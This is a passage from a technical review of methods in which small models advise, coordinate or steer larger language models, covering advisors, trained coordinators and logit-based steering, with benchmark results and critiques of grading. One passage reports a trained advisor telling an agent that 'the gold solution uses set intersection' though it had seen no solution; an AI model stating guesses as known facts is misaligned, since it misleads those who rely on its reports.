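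The gain may not depend on choosing the right directives for each question, although this result seems to show that it does. On the same validation questions, Koyluoglu gave the agent no directives, only one fixed strategy for every question, which was to take figures from the tables in filings. The agent met 69.1% of essential criteria, compared with 69.2% with the trained advisor.

On the 220 public questions, the advisor did outperform the fixed strategy. Koyluoglu made this comparison with the agent set up as the company deploys it, which gives lower scores than those on the leaderboard.

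| Advice given to the agent | Essential criteria met | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 45.4% |
| The same strategy for every question | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Trained advisor | 59.9% | 52.6% |

A few fixed sentences thus provide two thirds of the gain on essential criteria and seven eighths of the gain on all criteria. The advisor's question-by-question choices add one or two points, a difference that chance might produce in a single run. The fixed strategy came from HSAD's analysis of failures, so studying the agent's mistakes seems worthwhile, but the evidence that a small model is needed at runtime is much weaker.

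Koyluoglu tried to improve the advisor with reinforcement learning. Running the agent for every trial would have cost too much, so he rewarded the advisor for matching the teacher, with partial credit for choosing a fairly good strategy. The advisor again ended up recommending filing tables for almost every question, because that choice alone earned 67% of the available credit for strategy. A stricter reward restored some variety and brought the advisor's directives closer to the teacher's on the training questions, but the agent scored no better than before.

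### The company behind the test

Koyluoglu works at Samaya AI, which built both the agent and the benchmark. The advisor's training questions and the 220 test questions come from the same pool of more than 4,500 questions, and the same group of experts wrote the grading criteria. The advisor wasn't trained on any of the test questions, but it may have learned what these experts tend to put in their criteria as well as what makes financial research better.

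The quality of those criteria is disputed. In *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, theagenticanalyst, a competitor of Samaya, read all 220 answer keys and found faults in 163, of which 75 were bad enough to fail a correct answer. One question is about Molson Coors's sales volumes, but 52 of its 53 essential data criteria are about net sales. As a check on bias, two AI models from rival companies then reviewed 73 of the suspect keys mixed with 20 that had seemed sound, without being told which were which. Both found problems in 67 of the 73 and in 5 of the 20. One model judged that 54 of the suspect keys would fail a correct answer, while the other judged that only 29 would.

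Faulty answer keys affect the agent with and without advice, so they don't by themselves explain the gain. But an advisor trained on keys by the same people who wrote the test keys could learn their quirks. A test on questions from unrelated experts would show how much of the gain remains.

### What an advisor can read from the task

Koyluoglu's other experiments are more informative about what an advisor can learn, but they aren't evidence that a small model can steer a larger one, because in all of them the agent was Qwen3 4B and the advisor was trained from the same 4B model.

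In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, such as green slim-fit trousers in size xx-large. On tasks where even the best strategy fell short of a perfect purchase, unselected options accounted for 69% of the lost score. A generic reminder to inspect all the option buttons and click every required one didn't help, but the agent did better with advice that turned the options in the request into exact instructions, such as to click the size button labelled "xx-large" before buying. With the full advice, the agent's score on 500 tasks rose from 54.6 to 63.4, and the share of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

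The advisor copied the options correctly in all 200 validation tasks, but this required no understanding of shopping, since a simple pattern-matching program extracted them equally well. Instructions about options alone brought the share of perfect purchases to 19.4%. Some sensible-sounding advice lowered the agent's score. For example, when told to verify the product type and price, the agent began to reject suitable products and search again, and its score fell by 1.85 points.

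BIRD is a test of turning questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. The agent had the database schema, which lists the tables and their columns, but the advisor had only the question and a short hint. For a question about posts by the user "csgillespie", the agent without advice searched a name column in the table of posts and got the wrong answer. When the advisor gave the instruction to join descriptive tables if a question names a person or thing, the agent looked up the name in the table of users and answered correctly. That rule works for many databases, but without the schema, the advisor couldn't specify which table or column to use.

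On 1,074 questions, the advisor raised the agent's accuracy from 40.04% to 43.11%. Koyluoglu judges how much better the advisor could have done by comparing advisors with several reference scores, each expressed as a gain over the agent alone.

| Test | Best strategy as first recorded | Best strategy run again | Teacher's advice | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance, validation (essential criteria) | not reported | not reported | +6.3 | +6.2 |
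| WebShop, validation | +9.59 | +6.49 | not reported | +8.16 |
| BIRD, test | +20.11 | +11.27 | not reported | +3.07 |

The first column overstates what is possible, because some strategies win by luck. Suppose nine strategies each have a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. There is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, but that strategy still has only a 20% chance when the agent tries it again. Running the winner again gives a fairer target, and on BIRD the advisor captured about 27% of the gain measured this way. On WebShop, the advisor did better than the best strategy because none of the strategies contained the exact options.

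On BIRD, the agent answered 430 questions correctly alone and 463 with advice. The advised agent got 72 questions wrong that the agent alone had got right, so it must also have corrected 105 wrong answers. It therefore corrected about 16% of the agent's wrong answers (the recovery rate) and lost about 17% of its right ones (the disruption rate), although ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of both. If those rates stayed the same, the advice would lower the score of any agent that already answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

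Most of the harm came from applying a directive where it didn't fit, such as changing a correct "CA" to "California". The advice also worked least well on the hardest questions, where the agent most needed help. It raised scores by 5.19 points on questions that BIRD labels simple and by 0.93 on moderate ones, but lowered them by 4.21 on challenging ones.

Koyluoglu examined 180 questions that the agent got wrong both with and without advice. In 94% of cases, the list contained a directive for the underlying mistake, so a lack of suitable directives wasn't the main problem. Running all nine strategies and choosing an answer by comparing the query results raised accuracy by about 6 points, twice the advisor's gain. This needs nine attempts per question but no advisor.

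### Shared rules and input-specific facts

HSAD's teacher has privileged information, which is available in training but not at runtime. Whether the advisor can learn from such a teacher depends on the kind of information. The advisor can learn a rule shared across inputs, such as "say when a company does not disclose a figure", from many examples and apply it to a new question. It can use a fact about one input only if it can find or infer that fact from what it sees. WebShop's options met this condition because they were in the request, but BIRD's table and column names did not meet it.

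*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports the same pattern in a related method, in which one model is both teacher and student but only the teacher is given extra information. Training worked when that information was a fixed set of instructions and failed when it was the answer to a particular mathematics problem. Because the student isn't given the answer, it learns a kind of average of what the teacher would do with many different answers, which is worse guidance than what the teacher would do with any one of them.

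Giving the teacher more detailed information therefore doesn't guarantee a better advisor. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, a robot that sees only camera images can learn from a teacher with privileged information if it can infer that information from the images. By the same reasoning, an obvious next experiment on BIRD is to show the advisor the schema. This would remove one obstacle, but a small advisor might still choose the wrong table.

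Shared rules can be specific to an agent as well as a task. Koyluoglu expects that advice about where to find information will work for other agents and that advice about one agent's blind spots will be less useful to them, but tested neither prediction. The best evidence on whether advice transfers comes from Agrawal and colleagues, whose advisors also learn from reviewed failures. They swapped advisors between Gemini and Claude agents without retraining. In both directions, the agents scored 3.1 points higher than with swapped advisors that had learned from rewards alone.

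The agent's capability may also determine which rules are useful. The 4B shopping agent needed exact instructions, while the finance agent benefited from general ones. Koyluoglu suggests that a stronger agent can decide when a general directive applies and a small one can't. That would be encouraging for small advisors of strong agents, since such advisors learn general rules best. However, the two agents had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

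### Advice that the agent can carry out

Advice can be correct and still fail because the agent can't follow it. Lingam and colleagues built their training method, ExecTune, around executability, the chance that the agent can faithfully carry out the advisor's strategy. Let *q*(*s*, *z*) be the chance that the agent carries out strategy *z* well on problem *s*. An advisor may write different strategies for the same problem, so its average executability is

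$$\alpha(s) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\, q(s,z)$$

where π(*z* | *s*) is the probability that the advisor writes strategy *z*. If an advisor writes a strategy with a 90% chance of good execution 60% of the time, and one with a 40% chance the rest of the time, its average executability is 0.70.

Lingam and colleagues prove that higher executability puts a tighter limit on how far the advised agent can fall behind a stronger model. The proof assumes that the agent behaves exactly like the stronger model whenever it executes a strategy well. The limit is also loose. For a task with one step and a maximum reward of 1, it is 2(1 − α), where α is executability, so an executability of 0.70 still allows a gap of 0.6.

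Executability is also difficult to measure separately from success. In the experiments, an execution counts as good if the final answer is right. This test doesn't distinguish a strategy the agent couldn't follow from one it followed faithfully to a wrong answer, and it doesn't detect when an agent ignored a bad strategy and succeeded anyway. Executability is therefore more useful as an aim for training than as an explanation of the results.

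ExecTune's first stage, described earlier, trains the advisor on a strong model's successful strategies. The strong model sees each problem's solution before writing a strategy, and revises the strategy if the agent fails with it. ExecTune then adds a reinforcement learning stage. HSAD also tests its overall strategies on the agent, but it doesn't test each finished piece of advice before training on it.

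In these experiments, the advisor was Qwen3 1.7B, and the agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku for mathematics (GSM8K) and Claude 3 Haiku for programming (KodCode and HumanEval). Both agents date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models on the FrontierFinance leaderboard. All scores are percentages of problems solved.

| | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor model alone | 73.39 | 47.47 | 71.39 |
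| Agent alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
| Agent with untrained advisor | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| Agent with advisor trained on examples only | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
| Agent with advisor trained as in Advisor Models | 84.61 | 79.29 | 79.88 |
| Agent with ExecTune advisor | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

On GSM8K, where the gain was largest, the small model scored higher alone than the agent did, so that result doesn't show a weaker model steering a stronger one. KodCode is a better test, because the advisor scored 21 points lower than the agent and still raised the agent's score by 15 points, or about 30 of the 200 test problems. This is good evidence that an advisor can improve an agent's performance on a task the advisor does much worse itself, at least when a strong model has supplied the advisor's training examples. All three tests involve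 a single strategy and a single answer, so they don't show whether the method would help a current agent through a long task.

One of the published strategies also shows a side effect of learning from a teacher that has seen the answers. For a problem that asks whether every book on one list appears on another, the trained advisor tells the agent that "the gold solution uses set intersection", even though the advisor has seen only the problem. It seems to have picked up the teacher's habit of referring to a solution. The suggestion happens to work here, but on a harder problem the advisor could state a wrong guess just as confidently, and the agent couldn't tell that it was a guess.

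## A small coordinator that assigns work to larger models

A coordinator has to choose the right models and call them in the right order, but it can leave the problem itself to them, whereas an advisor has to provide useful advice about the problem. The main test of this idea is the Conductor, a 7B model that Nielsen and colleagues introduced in December 2025.

### How the Conductor learns to plan

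The Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts, including the instructions and which answers each worker can read. A program then runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's answer. In its basic form, the Conductor therefore can't revise the plan if a worker returns a bad result.

The Conductor had seven workers to choose from. Three were leading commercial models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and the other four were open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt identified them only by number, so the Conductor couldn't rely on prior knowledge of a model like GPT-5 and had to learn from results what each worker was good at.

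The researchers trained the Conductor from Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on 960 problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning. A plan got a reward of 0 if the program couldn't parse it, 0.5 if it could be parsed but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. Training ran for 200 rounds, with four questions per round and 64 plans per question, for a total of 51,200 plans. The Conductor itself needed only two GPUs, but the worker models also had to run to carry out the plans.

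### One problem, two plans

One of the paper's examples is a programming problem in which the task is to count the "complete" subarrays of a list. A subarray is an unbroken stretch of the list, and it is complete if it contains every distinct value in the list. The list 1, 3, 1, 2, 2 has four complete subarrays.

The Conductor assigned one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and a second to implement it in Python. The second worker had access to the first one's answer.

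Instead of checking every stretch of the list, a fast program finds the shortest complete stretch from each starting point and counts all the longer ones without checking them. In the example, the shortest complete stretch is 1, 3, 1, 2 from the first position and 3, 1, 2 from the second, and each has one longer stretch. No later starting point works, so the total is four. The Conductor supplied none of this reasoning, but it had to determine that the problem needed an efficient method, that one model could design the method and another could code it, which models to use, and that the coding model would need to see the design.

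In another plan for the same problem, the Conductor assigned Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyze the problem and break it into subtasks, and directed two other workers to follow Gemini's instructions, so the small model had to do little more than choose which model to put in charge.

### Results against the best worker

Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They first ran the workers at full strength, then limited each one to short answers and minimal reasoning.

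| | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers at full strength** | | |
| Best single worker | 82.9% (GPT-5) | 84.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Conductor | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| **Workers restricted** | | |
| Best single worker | 57.5% (GPT-5) | 75.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Same worker, five times the output limit | 58.4% | not reported |
| Same worker, five rounds of self-revision | 57.6% | not reported |
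| Conductor | 64.3% | 81.3% |

At full strength, the Conductor's lead is about two of 175 problems on LiveCodeBench and five of 198 on GPQA. It also used more computation than the single worker, since its plans average three steps and the worker answers once.

The restricted test is closer to an equal comparison, and the Conductor leads by about six points on LiveCodeBench in that test. But a higher output limit doesn't make a model set to minimal reasoning think for longer, so the self-revision row is the better control. The restriction may also exaggerate the benefit of coordination. An outside plan probably helps a model more when it can do little planning of its own, which would explain why the lead on LiveCodeBench almost disappears without the restriction.

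The researchers compared the Conductor with majority voting on only one benchmark, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The best worker scored 91.6% when it answered each question five times and the majority answer counted. The Conductor scored 93.1% and used fewer than half as many tokens. The researchers made no such comparison on GPQA, where voting would be just as easy.

### Where the gain comes from

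Combining several strong models can work worse than using one alone. In Mixture-of-Agents, all seven workers answer and another model call combines their answers. This method scored 38.6% on the restricted LiveCodeBench test, far below GPT-5 alone, because wrong answers from the weaker workers often misled the combining model. Nielsen and colleagues picked the combining model at random, so a better choice might have reduced the gap.

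Three further experiments separate the parts of the Conductor's own contribution, and the answer differs between the two benchmarks.

On GPQA, the benefit comes from having different models available. When GPT-5 filled every role at full strength, the score was 82.6%, almost the same as GPT-5 alone. Training the coordinator made no difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinating the three commercial models from only a prompt, the score was 87.6%, compared with 87.5% for the Conductor. Matching Gemini 2.5 Pro is an achievement for a 7B model, but a user could get the same result on GPQA without training anything.

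Training the coordinator mattered a great deal on LiveCodeBench. The untrained Gemini coordinator scored 70.3% and an untrained GPT-5 coordinator scored 67.4%, both well below the 82.9% that GPT-5 scores by answering directly. With all seven workers to choose from, the GPT-5 coordinator fell to 50.9%. It didn't know which models were poor at these problems and sometimes gave a weak model the final check, mistakes that the Conductor had learned to avoid.

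The wording of the instructions also matters for code. The researchers trained another version that chose the workers and what they could read, but gave every worker the same instruction to solve the question. On the restricted LiveCodeBench test, it scored 58.6%, about the same as GPT-5 with the higher output limit. On the other three benchmarks in that test, using the same instruction lowered the score by less than one point.

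### Knowing who is competent

A coordinator can be useful without knowing any answers. Suppose that one worker gets 90% of physics questions right and 60% of biology questions, that a second worker has the opposite strengths, and that a test contains equal numbers of both. Either worker alone scores 75%. If a coordinator identifies the subject correctly with probability *a* and picks the worker accordingly, the score is

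$$0.9a + 0.6(1-a) = 0.6 + 0.3a$$

The coordinator beats either worker whenever *a* is above one half, and at *a* = 0.9 it scores 87%. Telling physics questions from biology questions is much easier than answering them, so a small model may be able to sort them almost perfectly.

The coordinator in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has 0.6 billion parameters, and training adjusts fewer than 20,000 of them. At each of up to five turns, the coordinator only picks a worker and one of three roles for it: planning, doing the work or checking it. A program discards any text the coordinator writes. Training tries many small random changes to the adjustable parameters and moves towards the ones that help the team solve more problems.

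With the workers at full strength, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5. It also scored higher than the Conductor, although its coordinator is less than a tenth of the size and writes no instructions. With restricted workers, the Conductor scored higher, with 64.3% to Trinity's 61.5%. Written instructions may therefore matter less when the workers can reason at length.

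The internal state of Trinity's coordinator seems to encode mostly the type of question. From that state, a simple classifier could identify without error which of four benchmarks a question came from. The coordinator can use this information to learn that GPT-5 is good at competitive programming without judging whether a particular program is correct.

A coordinator is limited by how well it can judge its workers. On RLPR, a set of general reasoning questions, choosing workers at random scored about 32%, while the Trinity coordinator scored 40.7%, so the learned choices helped. But using Gemini for every turn, with Trinity choosing only the roles, scored 43.0%. No choice of worker helps with a question that every worker gets wrong, and a coordinator can learn which workers are competent only from problems that someone can grade.

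### ToolOrchestra and the price of an answer

A coordinator that sees each result before its next decision can also save money by trying a cheap model first. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained such a coordinator, Orchestrator-8B, from Qwen3 8B. In each of up to 50 turns, it can search, run code or call another model. In testing, the models it could call ranged from a 7B mathematics model to GPT-5.

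Part of the training data was synthetic. A language model invented databases and software tools for ten fields such as finance and travel, then wrote tasks with known correct actions. The researchers removed tasks that models couldn't solve in eight attempts and tasks that needed no action. The paper lists 4,063 tasks, but according to NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, training used only 552 synthetic problems. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices across examples so the coordinator couldn't learn a fixed routine.

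The reward combines correctness, cost, speed and the user's preferences about tools. For an attempt τ, it is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \sum_k p_k\, \tilde{m}_k(\tau) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each *m̃*ₖ is one measure of the attempt, rescaled so that the worst attempt in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. For a tool, the measure is how often the attempt used it. The weight *p*ₖ is how much the user cares about that measure. Suppose a user gives correctness and cost a weight of 1 each and everything else 0, and attempts at a task cost between 4 and 24 cents. A correct attempt that cost 10 cents scores 1 for correctness and 0.7 for cost, or 1.7 in total. A wrong answer scores 0, however little it cost. A user with confidential files could instead give high weights to local search and to models that run on the company's own machines.

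Su and colleagues tested the system in November 2025 on three benchmarks. They used the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which are very difficult and cover many academic subjects. FRAMES questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service in telecoms, retail and air travel. In the table, basic tools are search, code execution and task-specific functions. The coordinators could also call other models. Costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

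| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3¢ |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| Untrained Qwen3 8B as coordinator | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
| Untrained GPT-5 as coordinator | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |
| Untrained Claude Opus 4.1 as coordinator | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |

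This is the clearest case of a much weaker model directing a stronger one, because the table shows how little Qwen3 8B can do alone. Most of its improvement comes from access to strong models. On HLE, that access raised its score by 26 points, and training added 6.5.

The coordinator's advantage over GPT-5 working alone, though, comes entirely from training. The untrained 8B coordinator scored about five points below GPT-5 on every benchmark, and the trained one scored two to two and a half points above it. Prompted models tended to send most of their calls to one or two workers. In a pilot study, Qwen3 8B called GPT-5 73% of the time, while GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5 mini 98% of the time.

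The evidence that Orchestrator-8B saves money is more convincing than the evidence that it improves accuracy. It cost less than a third as much as GPT-5 with basic tools, but its lead in accuracy is small and the paper gives no margins of error. On τ²-Bench, OpenAI reports a score of 84.2 for GPT-5, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce OpenAI's result.

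The researchers also replaced most of the models with ones that Orchestrator-8B hadn't seen in training, and gave it a short description of each. It scored 22.0 on HLE, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench. These scores are lower than with the original models, but the new set didn't include GPT-5, and every other coordinator using the new set did worse than Orchestrator-8B. A small model can apparently use written descriptions of what other models are good at, and doesn't have to learn it all by trial and error.

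### A manager with no training

Some of the benefit of coordination may not require a trained coordinator or a second model. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) used one model for every role and gave the manager only a short, general prompt. The manager wrote a plan and a list of tasks, and fresh copies of the model did the tasks one at a time, passing on notes and code through shared files. For the 73 of the 100 problems that came with public tests the system could run, the manager also saw whether the latest program passed them.

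The researchers ran five models on 100 recent, hard LiveCodeBench problems, five times each. They also counted how often only the managed version succeeded and how often only the single call did. These counts give the recovery and disruption rates, respectively, which the studies of trained coordinators don't report.

| Model | Single call | With manager | Recovery rate | Disruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
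| Qwen3.8 27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | 81% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | 49% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | 62% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | 38% | 1% |

All these gains are larger than the Conductor's one-point lead over GPT-5 at full strength, and the manager rarely caused a failure in an attempt that would have succeeded. The problems and models differ, so this doesn't prove that an untrained manager is better. But these results make it hard to attribute a gain to a small trained coordinator unless the experiment also includes one strong model managing itself.

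Gao and colleagues didn't compare the manager with a baseline given the same amount of extra computation. The manager used about three times as many output tokens as a single call, and it had information from the public tests that a single call lacked. Part of the largest gain, 25.6 points, came from avoiding a technical failure. Qwen3.8 27B often reasoned until it reached its output limit, and in 35 of 500 single calls it produced no program. The manager solved 28 of those 35 problems, which accounts for 5.6 points of the gain.

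The manager also hurt performance in some settings. In a single run with an earlier version of the system, Qwen3.6 35B with reasoning turned off fell from 35% to 27%. On one problem, the planning stage found the right shortcut but rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower method, which a worker then implemented with a bug.

### Fugu and the current scores

Sakana AI, the company behind the Conductor and Trinity, has since turned both into products. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), Fugu extends Trinity and picks one worker at each turn, while Fugu-Ultra extends the Conductor and writes full plans. Their workers include Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The report doesn't give the size of either coordinator, so the two products are evidence about coordination but not necessarily about small models.

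| Benchmark, June 2026 | Best of the three workers | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 88.5 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HLE, without tools | 49.8 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 69.2 | 59.0 | 73.7 |

Gao and colleagues dropped GPQA because scores on it are now so high that a coordinator has little room to improve them. HLE scores have also risen well beyond Orchestrator-8B's 37.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Sakana AI's comparison omits FRAMES and replaces τ²-Bench with the banking tasks of the newer τ³-Bench, on which Fugu scored 21.7 and the best single worker 20.6.

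Part of Fugu's 4.7-point lead on LiveCodeBench could come from differences in grading. Gao and colleagues found that the benchmark's standard grader failed correct programs that read their input in a certain way. Correcting this raised some scores by more than 12 points and left others unchanged, depending on each model's coding style. Sakana AI repaired a similar fault in the software it used to grade Fugu, but took the workers' scores from another organization's tests. The Conductor's and Trinity's leads over GPT-5 are even smaller, so a similar fault could account for them too.

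Across the report's 11 benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra beat its best worker on seven, tied on one and lost on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, sending every task to Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored ten points higher than letting Fugu choose the worker, which shows the risk of relying on a coordinator's judgment of its workers.

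## Small models that shift a large model's word choices

A coordinator selects which model does the work, and that model then writes on its own. A small model can also intervene during the writing by changing how likely the large model is to produce each word.

### How the shift works

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding a fixed amount to one token's logit therefore multiplies that token's result by a fixed factor before the division.

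Proxy tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, takes the amount to add from two versions of a small model, one tuned and one untuned. For a possible next token *x*, the new score is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{large}}(x) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{untuned}}(x)\big]$$

The weight α sets the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments, which amounts to multiplying the large model's probability by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities.

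| Token | Large model's probability | Small pair's ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Tuning made the small model half as likely to choose A and twice as likely to choose B, so B overtakes A. The products happen to add up to 1, so they need no rescaling. With α at 0.5, A and B would tie, and with α at 2, B's probability would rise to 83%. If the large model had started with 0.9 for A and 0.05 for B, the same ratios would have left A well ahead, with products of 0.45 and 0.1. The small model therefore has the most influence when the large model is undecided.

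### What proxy tuning achieved

In 2024, Liu and colleagues steered an untuned Llama 2 70B with two Llama 2 7B models, one tuned and one untuned. An untuned model has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. For the DS-1000 coding test, they used a 7B model tuned on code.

| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended requests (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
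| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| DS-1000, coding (% solved within ten attempts) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models on the instruction-following tests, but only 53% on mathematics. The tuned 7B model beat the untuned 70B model on every test in the table, so these aren't cases of a weaker model steering a stronger one. The pair can still do better than either model alone, though on DS-1000 the small model did better by itself.

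The same paper has one test with a real capability gap between the small and large models. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on recent news articles and used it to steer GPT-3.5 on about 3,500 multiple-choice questions about the news. The small model scored 37.2% alone, but steering with it raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%. The researchers had searched for articles relevant to the test questions, so a small model trained on ordinary news would probably have helped less.

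*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In it, a 1.5B model trained for long reasoning uses the same formula to steer Qwen2.5 32B into reasoning at length. The steering typically made "Wait" the most probable next word, which led the large model to check what it had just written. The small model was clearly weaker than the large one on three of the six tests.

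| Test (% correct, average of eight attempts) | 1.5B alone | 32B alone | 32B steered | 32B trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, competition mathematics | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, 200 problems | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

Longer answers alone don't seem to explain the gains. When the researchers instead inserted "Wait" each time the large model was about to stop, it often kept repeating the same conclusion, and its accuracy was generally lower than with steering.

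The gains were smaller when the large model already had training in long reasoning. On the 2024 AIME competition, a 1.5B model that scored 30.0% by itself raised a 32B model with this training from 45.8% to 47.5%, or four more correct answers in 240 attempts. The largest gains in this research came when the small model had training that the large model lacked. Current agents may therefore gain less, because they have already had extensive training in following instructions and reasoning.

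### Direction without knowledge

A small model can steer a large one on a subject it has learned little about because the subtraction cancels whatever the small model's two versions have in common, including their mistakes. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives a high probability to cities but can't identify the right one. The small untuned model also gives a high probability to his year of birth. The difference between them therefore favours cities over years, and the large model supplies the right city.

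Suppose the tuned and untuned small models both give the wrong city four times the probability of the right one. Tuning has then raised both cities' probabilities by the same factor, so the large model's own probabilities determine which city it favors. If tuning had also changed the ratio between the two cities, it would have affected the answer.

Across three model families, Mitchell and colleagues found that this combination captured nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy from a small tuned model to a large tuned one. It captured less of the improvement in helpfulness, which came mainly from tuning a larger model. A small steerer can thus approximate the effect of tuning the large model, but it misses some of what the large model would have learned from its own tuning.

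The words that change most are consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of each equation in a steered 13B model's mathematics answers. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side, which sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, which gives the result. On TruthfulQA, the phrases that gained most included "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

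*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) went further and let the small tuned model write the next word whenever the large untuned model's top choice had a probability below about 0.3 or 0.4. The small model wrote only about 10% of the text, mostly list numbers and openings such as "Great". On GSM8K, a 2B tuned model scored 63.8% alone and the untuned Gemma 2 27B scored 6.7%, but together they reached 74.6%. Performance improved a lot with a larger untuned model but little with a larger tuned one, as one would expect if the tuned model supplies mainly style and format.

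### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Value-guided decoding replaces the pair of small models with one value model. This model reads the text so far with a candidate token added, and gives a number *V* that estimates how good the finished answer will be. The new probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{large}}(x)\, e^{\beta V(x)}$$

where β sets the strength. If β is 1 and the value model rates B one point above A, B gains on A by a factor of about 2.7. In the earlier example, this would also put B ahead.

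Earlier methods did this at every token. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, introduced a method called SIA that intervenes only where the large model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x p_{\text{large}}(x) \ln p_{\text{large}}(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. SIA steers when entropy exceeds a threshold, and about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks. At that threshold, SIA would not steer in the example with A, B and C, which has an entropy of 0.90, but it would steer if three tokens were equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1.10. The value model then rates only the large model's ten most probable tokens, so it cannot make the large model choose a word that was very unlikely.

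Hu and colleagues trained the value models on about 117,000 responses scored by an 8B reward model, a model trained to rate answers. Most of their experiments paired the model being steered with a value model of the same size, from 0.6B to 4B. The best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. In one test, GPT-4o rated answers to 100 everyday requests from 1 to 10. The untuned Qwen3 4B averaged 7.17 on its own, 7.18 with every token steered, and 7.69 with SIA, about the same as the developer's own tuned version (7.62). On 100 harmful requests, SIA raised the rating from 6.63 to 9.34.

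The researchers also used a 4B value model to steer Qwen3 8B and 14B, and a 3B value model to steer Llama 3.1 8B. They report that the smaller value models steered effectively, and that the best share of tokens to steer was often even lower than with models of equal size. But the paper presents these results only as a graph. The reward model that scored the results also belongs to the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the value models may have learned preferences that the two reward models share. GPT-4o's ratings provide a check on this, but only for pairs of equal size.

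### Where the direction is wrong

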